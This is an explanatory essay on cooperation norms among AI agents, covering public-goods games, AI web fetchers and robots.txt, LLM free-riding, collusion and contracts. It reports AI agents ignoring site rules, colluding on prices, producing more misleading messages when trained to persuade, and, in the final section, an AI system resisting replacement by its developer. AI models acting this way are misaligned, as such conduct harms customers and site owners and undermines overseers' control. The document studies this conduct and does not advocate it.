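# Cooperation norms among AI agents, and agents that do not sign them

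## Shared norms, signers and non-signers among AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, such as opening a web page, making an offer for a used bicycle or writing to another program. Many agents now run on a large language model and act for one person or company, the agent's owner. Agents with different owners increasingly meet in the same markets, forums and computer networks, where they can gain from cooperation norms. A cooperation norm is a rule that leaves everyone better off if everyone keeps it, such as a limit on how often each agent may query a shared server. These norms are fragile because an owner may do even better if its own agent breaks the rule while the others keep it.

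AI agents that serve their owners well can still end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how interacting AI systems can fail. They imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if every assistant did it, nobody could rely on finding a table.

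### Where agents with different owners meet

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI developer's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. Buyer and seller both wanted a deal, but each wanted a better price, and bargaining skill mattered. The company ran four versions of the market, two of which mixed a stronger and a weaker Claude model. Among items that sold at least twice across the four versions, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The owners were also colleagues and the agents all came from one developer, so the smooth trading is weak evidence about markets of strangers.

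Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026 and admits only AI agents, has a much larger and more mixed population. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the forum's front page listed more than 2.8 million agents, many of which work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. Agents there police some conduct without a central moderator. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that invoked a norm against such instructions. The evidence consists only of replies, so it does not show whether any agent changed its conduct as a result.

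AI companies publicly disagree about the rules for their agents on the open web. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors may read, but the file does not stop visitors that ignore it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) describes the web as a loose contract in which sites state their rules and visitors largely follow them, and examines what happens to that contract when an AI assistant fetches a page to answer someone's question. Anthropic says its fetchers respect robots.txt. OpenAI says that because a person starts such a fetch, the rules "may not apply". xAI states no position in its documentation. The trade publication PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed its language about complying with robots.txt for its user-initiated fetcher in December 2025, and that Google documented a similar exemption for user-requested fetches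 in March 2026.

Chen and colleagues set up two websites to test the fetchers and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no such request from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could trace to xAI's, which identifies itself as an ordinary browser. A fetcher that never reads robots.txt cannot be following it, but the file on the test sites allowed every visitor on every page, so the logs do not establish whether a fetcher that reads a ban will obey it.

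### A project shared by five agents

Hammond and colleagues use the term social dilemma for any situation in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. More exactly, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate.

Five agents share a project, and each may contribute 10 points or nothing. The project doubles every contribution and divides the result equally among all five, including those that gave nothing. A contribution of 10 therefore becomes 20 and returns 4 points to every agent. The table shows each agent's net gain or loss.

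| Agents that contribute | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | All five together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The group does best in the top row, but that row is not stable. If one agent withholds its contribution, it moves from 10 points to 16, while the other four drop from 10 to 6. Benefiting oneself at the group's cost in this way is called defecting. The bottom row is stable because an agent that contributes alone drops from 0 to −6. Game theorists call such a state an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium here is the worst row for the group. Whether language models behave this way is a question for experiments.

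The middle rows matter too, because a real agreement may not include everyone. Three contributors still net 2 points each, whereas they would get nothing if the project collapsed. If only two contribute, they lose points. So the agreement can still benefit those who keep it after one or two refusals, although those who refuse do considerably better.

### Norms, signers and false signers

A shared norm is a rule that a group of agents treats as binding. In the example, the obvious norm is "contribute your 10 points". Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish norms from conventions in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A convention, such as driving on the left, helps agents coordinate when they already want the same outcome. A norm governs agents whose interests partly conflict, and rewards and sanctions can back it up.

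Some writers also include enforcement in the definition of a norm. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe norms as expected standards of behaviour that group members share and enforce. Under that definition, robots.txt would be hard to classify. Many site owners and visitors treat it as a rule, but *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, classes it as a signal of preference that sites have repurposed as a licensing system. It seems better to leave enforcement out of the definition, so that one can ask whether anything sustains a given norm.

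A signer is an agent that has accepted the norm, and a non-signer is one that has not. A public commitment by the agent's developer would be enough, without a literal signature. An agent that has read a rule may still break it. *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents comply with websites' terms, found that one GPT agent fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service in 82.8% of cases, but complied in only 14.2%. Most violations in the test happened because agents misread the terms.

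Signing also differs from contributing. A non-signer may contribute its 10 points anyway because it thinks the project is worthwhile. A false signer accepts the agreement and then breaks it. This can do more damage than openly refusing to sign, since others may have contributed because they trusted its word. Evolutionary models of agreements treat false signing as a separate strategy.

Real cases can be hard to classify. *terms.txt* recounts an August 2025 report by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Perplexity reportedly did so under undeclared identities and from changing networks. If Perplexity had agreed to follow robots.txt for those fetches, this would be false signing. But PPC Land notes that Perplexity, like OpenAI, maintains that robots.txt rules may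 not apply to fetches that a user requests. For that traffic, Perplexity would be a non-signer. The classification depends on what the company had agreed to, which cannot be determined from a server log.

Whether an agent counts as a signer also depends on the norm, since an agent can sign one and ignore another. Websites can answer a request with a Retry-After header, which gives the time a visitor should wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues found that none of the services they tested, including Anthropic's, acted on it.

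### Why an agent does not sign

The most familiar reason for not signing is free-riding. The agent, or its owner, wants the others to keep the norm and expects to benefit without contributing. In the table, this agent gets 16 points while the four others net 6 each.

Other agents refuse because they disagree with the norm. They may think it unfair or badly designed, or they may follow a different one. Hammond and colleagues simulated the last case in traffic. They trained one language model to pull right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull left, following Indian practice. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain by blocking the vehicle. This was a coordination failure rather than a social dilemma, but it shows that an agent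 can depart from a local norm without being selfish.

An agent may also want the agreement but be unable to commit to it. Dafoe and colleagues define a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises. Better information does not solve it. In the five-agent project, all the agents may know the whole table and sincerely say they favour the top row, yet each would still gain 6 points by withholding at the end. It would help if each agent could bind itself to contribute on condition that the others do. An agent may be unable to do this, for instance because its owner can rewrite its instructions after it has promised, or because it has no authority to promise on the owner's behalf.

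The three reasons call for different responses. A payment may persuade a free-rider to cooperate, but it does nothing for an agent that cannot make its promise credible, and an agent that objects to the norm may want the norm changed. An outside observer cannot tell the three apart, because in each case all they see is that ten points are missing. Stated reasons are also an imperfect guide. For example, OpenAI's argument about user-requested fetches is a disagreement over the scope of a rule. Many people would find the argument reasonable, but it also gives OpenAI's product access to more pages.

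### Parties that the others cannot exclude

If the four contributors could keep the fifth agent from sharing the proceeds, they would have little reason to worry about it. They would split 80 points four ways and net 10 each, the same as if everyone had contributed. The non-signer becomes a problem when it is non-excludable, which it can be in two senses.

An agent that does not sign may keep using the good, as in the table, where the fifth agent draws its 16 points whatever it does. On the web, a publisher's opt-out in robots.txt does not stop a fetcher that never reads the file. Blocking the fetcher by other means requires recognising it, which is difficult when it uses browser identities. Chen and colleagues traced xAI's requests to more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100 requests only 38 came from hosting companies.

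A non-signer may still affect the good even if it gets nothing out of it. The table leaves this out, because a non-contributor there fails to add to the pool but cannot drain it. A web server is less protected, because it has to answer requests even when it delivers no page. When the test sites returned an error that makes a retry pointless, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each requested the page once, while xAI's sent between 4 and 14 requests, many at the same time. In a redirect loop, where each address only points to another, xAI's fetcher followed 57 to 77 redirects before stopping.

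Withholding a benefit can counter an agent that keeps using the shared good, but it has no effect on an agent that does damage from outside and does not seek a share.

### Rules that no agent can break, and rules with sanctions

The operator of the shared project could deduct 10 points from every account before the round begins, or it could let each agent choose whether to contribute and fine those that withhold. Yan and colleagues call the first kind of rule regimented, because it prevents violations, and the second regulated, because an agent can violate it and then face consequences. Dafoe and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "hard" commitment devices, which remove an option, and "soft" ones, which make it less attractive.

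An unbreakable rule has the advantage of binding every agent, including free-riders, objectors and false signers, so signing no longer matters. But to make a rule unbreakable, somebody must control the environment in which the agents act, and Yan and colleagues consider central control impractical in large systems spread over many machines. Such a rule also prevents an agent from breaking it for a good reason.

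Rules enforced by sanctions can allow exceptions, but they are more complicated to run. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a short program in which an agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, a second agent, bob, must fine her within two seconds or be removed from the system. The rule therefore needs someone to notice the breach, someone to judge the excuse, and someone to carry out the penalty, who also needs an incentive to do so.

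### When cooperation harms outsiders

The top row of the table, treated so far as the best outcome, can be bad for people outside the group. Suppose the five agents set prices for competing shops and "contributing" means keeping prices high. Customers then pay for the agents' 50 points, and an agent that refuses to sign and undercuts the others helps those customers. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. Their real-world example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt automatic pricing in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

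Language models can also collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated markets in which two firms, each controlled by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. With no rule against it, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. Prohibiting it in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. The researchers then added a public list of sanctions and a program that applied them based on market evidence, without directly altering the firms' choices. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The setting made enforcement easier because there were only two firms, outcomes were visible, and neither firm could escape the controller.

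## Why an agent gains by defecting

An agent in the five-agent project gets back only 4 of the 10 points it contributes, so contributing leaves it 6 points worse off, however many of the others contribute. If *k* others contribute, an agent that withholds earns 4*k* points, while an agent that contributes earns 4(*k* + 1) − 10, or 4*k* − 6. Game theorists call withholding a dominant strategy because it is the better choice whatever the others do.

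This calculation assumes that the agents play only once, that nobody pays or punishes anyone afterwards, and that each agent cares only about its own points. The first assumption fails when agents play repeatedly, and the second fails when there are contracts or sanctions. Training and prompting are attempts to change what an agent cares about.

### Temptation, fear and doubt

Two agents can withhold for different reasons. One expects the others to contribute and wants 16 points instead of 10. The other expects everyone else to withhold and doesn't want to lose 6 points as the only contributor. In the five-agent project, both expect to be exactly 6 points better off by withholding, so the size of the gain can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

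Different rules would separate temptation from fear. If the project returned points only when all five agents contributed, temptation would disappear, because an agent that withheld would lose its own gain of 10 points. Fear would remain, because a contributor would lose all 10 points if anyone else withheld. If the operator instead guaranteed that no contributor would end below zero, the fear of a loss would disappear, but an agent facing four contributors would still earn 6 points more by withholding. Assurance that the others will contribute helps with a fearful agent, but a tempted agent would still withhold.

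An agent may also be unsure what counts as a breach. The project avoids this problem because a contribution is either 10 points or nothing, but many norms are ambiguous, as the dispute over robots.txt and user-requested fetches shows. An agent can break an ambiguous norm without meaning to gain from it, or use the ambiguity as an excuse when it does.

### What makes defection more attractive

Agents are more tempted to defect when they know which round is last. If they play ten rounds and know it, nobody can respond to what happens in round ten, so an agent that contributes in that round just loses 6 points. If they all expect defection in round ten regardless, contributing in round nine brings no later benefit either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

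An agent also loses more by contributing when the group is larger. If the project still doubles every contribution, 10 points return 20/*n* to the contributor in a group of *n*. With two agents, the contributor loses nothing. With five it loses 6 points, and with a hundred it loses 9.8, although each agent would still gain 10 if all contributed. When one agent in the group of a hundred withholds its 10 points, each of the others loses only 0.2, so they have little reason to pursue that agent.

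Defectors are hard to hold accountable when other agents can't see their actions. For example, an agent that sees only its own payout of 16 points can work out that four agents contributed, but not which four. A defector that can easily return under a new name is just as hard to hold accountable.

Selection can spread defection even if no agent reasons about the game. In every row of the project's table that includes both contributors and non-contributors, a non-contributor earns 10 points more than a contributor, so owners who copied the highest-earning agent would always copy a non-contributor. If a group began with one non-contributor, the first agent to switch would raise its earnings from 6 points to 12. Each later switch would also gain that agent's owner 6 points, until all five agents had stopped contributing and earned nothing.

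### Language models in the same game

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave language models almost the same choice. Each of four players had 100 points to contribute or keep. The project doubled the contributions and split them equally among the players, so a player who contributed ended up with 50 fewer points than if they had kept theirs. The models chose once, without knowing what the others would do. Li and Shirado compared two models from each of four developers, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

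| Developer | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking) |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly, and DeepSeek's V3 gave little even without reasoning. The models in a pair may also differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado tested different amounts of reasoning within a single model. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered in one step and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps.

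The extra thinking alone may not have caused this. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the list ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's instructions did not include a selfish goal. The model may have filled in a missing goal with the one it associates with such games. An agent working for a company would usually have a goal already, and the effect of reasoning might then depend on that goal.

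In a second experiment, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. o1 gradually contributed more and GPT-4o less, but GPT-4o's decline was larger, so in groups with two of each, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5% to below 50%. An owner who compared its agent only with the others in the group would choose o1, even though groups with more o1 players earned less.

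These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models free-ride in such games. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lists *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, among the reports that models cooperate less when they reason better or are more capable.

### Agents optimised to win an audience

Selection can also happen during the training of a single model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers who chose between two competing messages, and training reinforced the message that most of them preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation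 and other harmful content.

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The trained model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, with a win rate of about 56%. In Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the model won slightly more often.

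The absolute increases are small, and the Llama exception shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming less truthful. Because the comparison is with untrained models, some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from competition. Still, the incentive resembles the one in the five-agent project. A seller gains by exaggerating slightly more than its rival. If the rival trains its model the same way, the two split the customers evenly again, and the customers read more misleading pitches from both.

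### The shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource that they can destroy. In its best-known version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons every month, or 10 per agent, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Other versions use a pasture and a polluted river. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of runs, and most models never succeeded.

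Temptation explains only part of this, because even a selfish agent has reason to leave enough fish in the lake for its own later catches. When a model chose a catch on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at this also made the resource last longer. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most failures came from weak foresight. Overuse rose by 22% without the monthly discussion.

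Doubt about what counts as a fair share also matters. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with agents that could not communicate. Agents that tried to predict one another reached a total gain of 207. With the same incentives, the gain rose to 400 when each agent instead used its public role and the task description to work out a division that the others would also arrive at.

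Later runs don't clearly show how much newer models have improved. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery while small ones failed without help. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful and the agents couldn't pass laws, the lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left in 72.5% of runs, and it lasted with no agent starving in 52.5%. In Rehm's version, an agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out once its savings can't cover a shortfall, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 53.3% from 2024.

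Cooperation may also be easier among agents with equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equally powerful agents kept a similar resource near capacity, while groups with unequal power depleted it sooner and more often.

### Training against a world that does not respond

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that models will not become cooperative just by becoming more capable. Developers train a model on fixed text, then against a frozen program that scores its answers, and then evaluate it on fixed tests. None of these changes in response to what the model does, but the people, institutions and other algorithms it meets after release do.

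Training treats the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching the next situation *s*′ as depending only on the current situation *s* and the action *a*. Once others adapt to the agent's policy π, its general way of acting, the probability also depends on π. The harder an agent exploits a pattern in others' past behaviour, the more reason they have to abandon it. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining.

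According to this argument, even a very capable model could fail to predict these reactions, because a large deployment creates situations without precedent in the data, people react to predictions about themselves, and their responses can combine in too many ways to model. Even an accurate prediction would leave the people affected without a say, and they might reject the resulting arrangement for that reason.

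El and Zou's experiment fits this argument well because their simulated readers never learned to distrust a seller that had misled them, so the training left out a penalty that real customers might impose. Li and Shirado's results fit less well, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always contributed even though they were trained with the kind of methods that Trivedi and colleagues criticise.

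Training an agent with responsive partners is not sufficient for cooperation. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, but a single round of the five-agent project has only one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. An agent trained with responsive partners could understand this and still withhold its contribution. Such training can also teach the wrong kind of cooperation, as with the pricing algorithms Trivedi and colleagues cite, which adapted to one another and learned to keep prices high. Training with responsive partners may still be necessary for cooperation. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such partners, then place both among strangers.

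The paper is more persuasive on whether competition will weed out uncooperative agents. Trivedi and colleagues accept that it can if partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish defectors before they do too much damage. They argue that AI agents often don't satisfy these conditions because they deal with one another anonymously and their developers can retrain them.

### Prosocial models and owners who decline them

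Some models cooperate without any special prompt, as the contribution rates of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback favours cooperative answers. Claude still contributed 93 times with extended thinking, so reasoning does not always remove the tendency.

A short prompt can help models that do worse. When Piatti and colleagues told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The prompt was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which may have mattered more than the ethics. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

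Other prompts more directly change how an agent weighs its own interest against the group's. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law expelling one named member when the lake could not feed all five. With the unmodified prompt, agents accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Li and Shirado cite work reporting that fine-tuning can also make models more prosocial, but they warn that free-riders easily exploit unconditional generosity.

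All of these methods depend on the agent's owner, who can write the self-interested sentence as easily as the communal one. If four owners run generous agents, the fifth can still be certain of earning 16 points instead of 10 by running a selfish one. The fifth owner might do this without being hostile, for example by choosing a reasoning model because it writes better code, or by training a model to sell more. A developer could try to make prosocial behaviour hard to remove, but the owner could then switch to another developer or retrain an open model, as El and Zou did.

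Piatti and colleagues came closest to testing this case. After four GPT-4o agents had managed a shared fishing lake for three months, a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Five of 15 runs succeeded (33.3%), compared with eight of 15 (53.3%) for groups without a newcomer. In one run the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others argued with it. But it had a reason to cut back, because it would have lost its own future catches if the lake had collapsed. An agent that withholds in a single round of the five-agent project has no future gains to lose.

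## Voluntary exchange through contracts and side payments

An owner who would never run a generous agent may still run one that trades. If one agent offers storage space for 5 points and another values the space at 8, both gain. If the second agent declines, each keeps what it had. A trade goes ahead only when both sides expect to gain, and neither has to share or understand the other's goals.

Duettmann (2024) applies this logic to advanced AI in *Gaming the Future*, which updates a book she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. People already disagree about what future they want, and AI systems may have goals that seem alien to humans. Since nobody can settle which goals are right, Duettmann recommends voluntary interaction as a rule of thumb. Players mostly agree to moves they expect to benefit from, so their choices tend to be "Pareto-preferred", meaning that they leave somebody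 better off and nobody worse off. Contracts make more deals possible because players can bind themselves to future actions.

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the earlier version of the book's chapter on AI, proposes bringing AI systems into the existing network of trade and institutions instead of building one dominant system with the right values. Its model is the US Constitution, which gave each official limited power and set institutions against one another. The proposal relies on every participant staying small enough for the others to restrain it.

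Consent also covers only the parties to a deal. When shops' agents collude on prices, for example, the customers haven't consented. A trade is Pareto-preferred only if it leaves no outsider worse off, and the traders' agreement is not evidence that outsiders are unharmed.

### Coase's argument and contracts that change payoffs

The outsiders could also try to bargain. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost, they will agree on the arrangement with the largest total benefit, whoever holds the legal right at the start. Suppose an agent queries a website heavily, which earns the agent's owner 5 points a day and costs the site 8. If the agent has a right to query, the site can pay the owner 6 points a day to stop, and both gain. If the site has a right to refuse, the owner would have to offer at least 8 points a day for permission, more than the querying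 earns. The querying stops in both cases, but the site has to pay only if the agent has the right to query.

Coase stressed that bargaining is rarely free. A site with thousands of unidentified visitors can't negotiate with each of them, and the customers of five colluding shops can't easily band together to pay the shops to lower their prices.

Parties that can bargain can use a contract to change the game they are playing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contract as a zero-sum change to the payoffs. If agent *i* earns *u*ᵢ in the original game, it earns *u*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ under the contract, where the transfers *t*ᵢ depend on what the agents do and add up to zero across all agents. These transfers are also called side payments.

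Suppose all five agents in the shared project sign a contract under which any agent that withholds its contribution pays 8 points, split equally among the other four. If the other four contribute, the fifth now earns 10 points by contributing and 16 − 8 = 8 by withholding. Contributing is better by 2 points whatever the others do, because withholding saves an agent 6 points but incurs the 8-point penalty. Any penalty above 6 points would also make contributing the better choice, and no agent pays it if all five contribute.

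Selfish agents would sign this contract if a single refusal cancelled it, since each expects 10 points with the contract and none without it. But if the contract still binds the other four when one agent refuses, that agent earns 16 points. The penalty deters signers from defecting but doesn't reduce the incentive to refuse.

### One-sided promises of payment

Agents might try promising to pay one another for cooperating instead of signing jointly. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analysed games in which each player can make such binding offers before play begins. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even if everyone knows everything about the game and writing contracts costs nothing. Their examples include contributions to public goods and the use of commons. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that one-sided promises do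 not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma.

A small example shows how such promises can fail. Two agents earn 20 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 10 points and the other earns 40. Each promises to pay the other 21 points for cooperating. Both then have reason to cooperate, the two payments cancel, and each earns 20.

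The first agent can do better by changing its promises. It now offers the second agent 11 points for cooperating, and promises to hand over 60 points if it cooperates itself. With the second promise, the first agent would lose so much by cooperating that everyone can expect it to defect. The second agent still cooperates, because −10 + 11 leaves it with 1 point instead of 0. The first agent ends up with 40 − 11 = 29 points, 9 more than before, but the pair's total falls from 40 to 30.

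The first agent would prefer a deal in which both cooperate and the second pays it 19 points, leaving the first with 39 points and the second with 1. But the first agent's own promise can't make the second pay, so it needs the second's consent. Tewolde and colleagues report that later work therefore turned to contracts that take effect only after players accept them, or to payments that players commit to in small steps.

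### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested voluntary contracts between agents that learned by trial and error to maximise their own reward. One agent proposed a contract, and any other agent could veto it. If all accepted, the program added the agreed transfers to their rewards during the game. The agents could still take any action.

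Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that selfish agents with such contracts will always maximise the group's total reward if every agent can observe the full state of the game, a single agent proposes the contract, and that agent has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. The result applies to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

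None of the other agents will accept less than it can get by refusing, so the proposer can keep at most the group's total minus the sum of those fallback amounts. The proposer therefore does best by choosing a contract that makes the total as large as possible.

By the same reasoning, the proposer can collect the entire gain. In the shared project, the largest total is 50 points, and each agent gets 0 without a contract. The proposer could combine the penalty for withholding with a signing fee of 10 points from each of the other four agents. They would all contribute and still end up with 0, while the proposer earned 50. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this might lower the group's total. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can use one proposal to strengthen its position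 before the next. The group may also no longer reach the best total.

The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning the river earns nothing. The contract set a payment for each piece of waste an agent removed. In Emergency Merge, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would lose points by letting the ambulance pass for free, so it could offer to pay them for staying behind it.

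In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward at every group size. Selfish agents without contracts did far worse, as did agents that could only give one another gifts. A standard learning algorithm performed poorly in Cleanup with four and eight agents, probably because the proposer had to choose contracts before anyone had learned how to respond to them. The researchers then trained the agents under random contracts before teaching them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, the agents matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the group's reward in nearly all versions of the three more complex games. The exception was a two-agent apple-harvesting game in which the agents barely interfered with each other.

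These results are good, but they come from contracts that somebody had already designed and could enforce. The researchers wrote each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. Because the program changed the rewards directly, no agent could sign and then refuse to pay. Language models also seem able to use contracts. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts brought the models about 80% of the way to the best collective outcome.

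Outside a simulation, contracts have gaps. The Foresight Institute points out that nobody can specify the right action for every future situation, so people rely on shared culture to fill in missing terms, and they risk losing future work if others think they broke a deal. An artificial agent may not understand the unstated terms, and a bad reputation may not deter it.

### Buying a refuser's signature

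When four agents sign and the fifth refuses, each signer nets 6 points and the refuser nets 16. If the fifth joined, all five would net 10, so the four signers would gain 16 points in total and the fifth would lose 6. The signers could therefore pay the fifth between 6 and 16 points in total to join without leaving anyone worse off.

At the lowest price, each signer pays 1.5 points and nets 8.5, while the former refuser nets 10 + 6 = 16. Every agent would rather receive that payment than help fund it, including agents that would have signed without payment. If more of them hold out for 6 points each, the total owed rises and fewer agents are left to fund it.

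| Agents that hold out | Total payment | Each paying agent nets | Each paid agent nets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 24 | −14 | 16 |

Paying a single holdout to sign secures the best outcome for the group, but if four of the five agents hold out, the remaining one would do better to abandon the project than to pay the others. The signers also can't easily reserve payments for agents with a genuine objection, since an agent that only wants the money can raise the same objection. They could agree that nobody contributes unless all five sign, which removes the reward for refusing, but then one mistaken refusal stops the project.

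The original logic of exchange fails here because an agent that refuses to sign still gains from the signers' cooperation. To get it to sign, they have to compensate it for giving up that free ride.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In its scenario, set in the distant future, wealthy people each value some shared good a little, and all would gain if they funded it together. Forethought's researchers first hoped that voluntary contracts would be enough, since very capable AI could make bargaining easy and promises credible. They became sceptical because people could still free-ride under those conditions.

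Advanced technology might create new ways to free-ride. Suppose an organiser asks only those who value a good to help pay for it. Someone who expects this request could alter their own values beforehand to stop caring about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would fund the good that this person originally wanted. An AI agent's owner could try something similar by editing the agent's instructions. If the organiser could verify people's past values, it might respond by promising in advance to ask everyone who ever valued the good to pay. But organisers and free-riders would then compete to commit first.

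Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that some types of one-shot voluntary mechanism cannot guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. The proof does not cover arrangements with several rounds, which Forethought spent less time on, so a workable one may exist. For now, Forethought favours government taxation over voluntary contracts.

### Parties that can take instead of trade

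Refusing a trade also does not protect a party if the other side can take what it wants by force. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to this problem. Two parties dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the first wins with probability *p*, and the conflict destroys a share *d* of the pot. The first party therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4.

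A party with an 80% chance of winning expects 0.64 from fighting, so it can demand at least that much in exchange for nothing but peace. Both sides may sign willingly, but the terms depend on what one of them could have taken by force. If both believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.64 and no split can satisfy them both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought.

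Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make trade more attractive than fighting. They consider future AI systems that match human abilities and pursue their own long-term goals. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. A developer would want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the first system would have reason to resist. In their model, each side's dominant strategy is then to disable or destroy the other, although both would be better off at peace.

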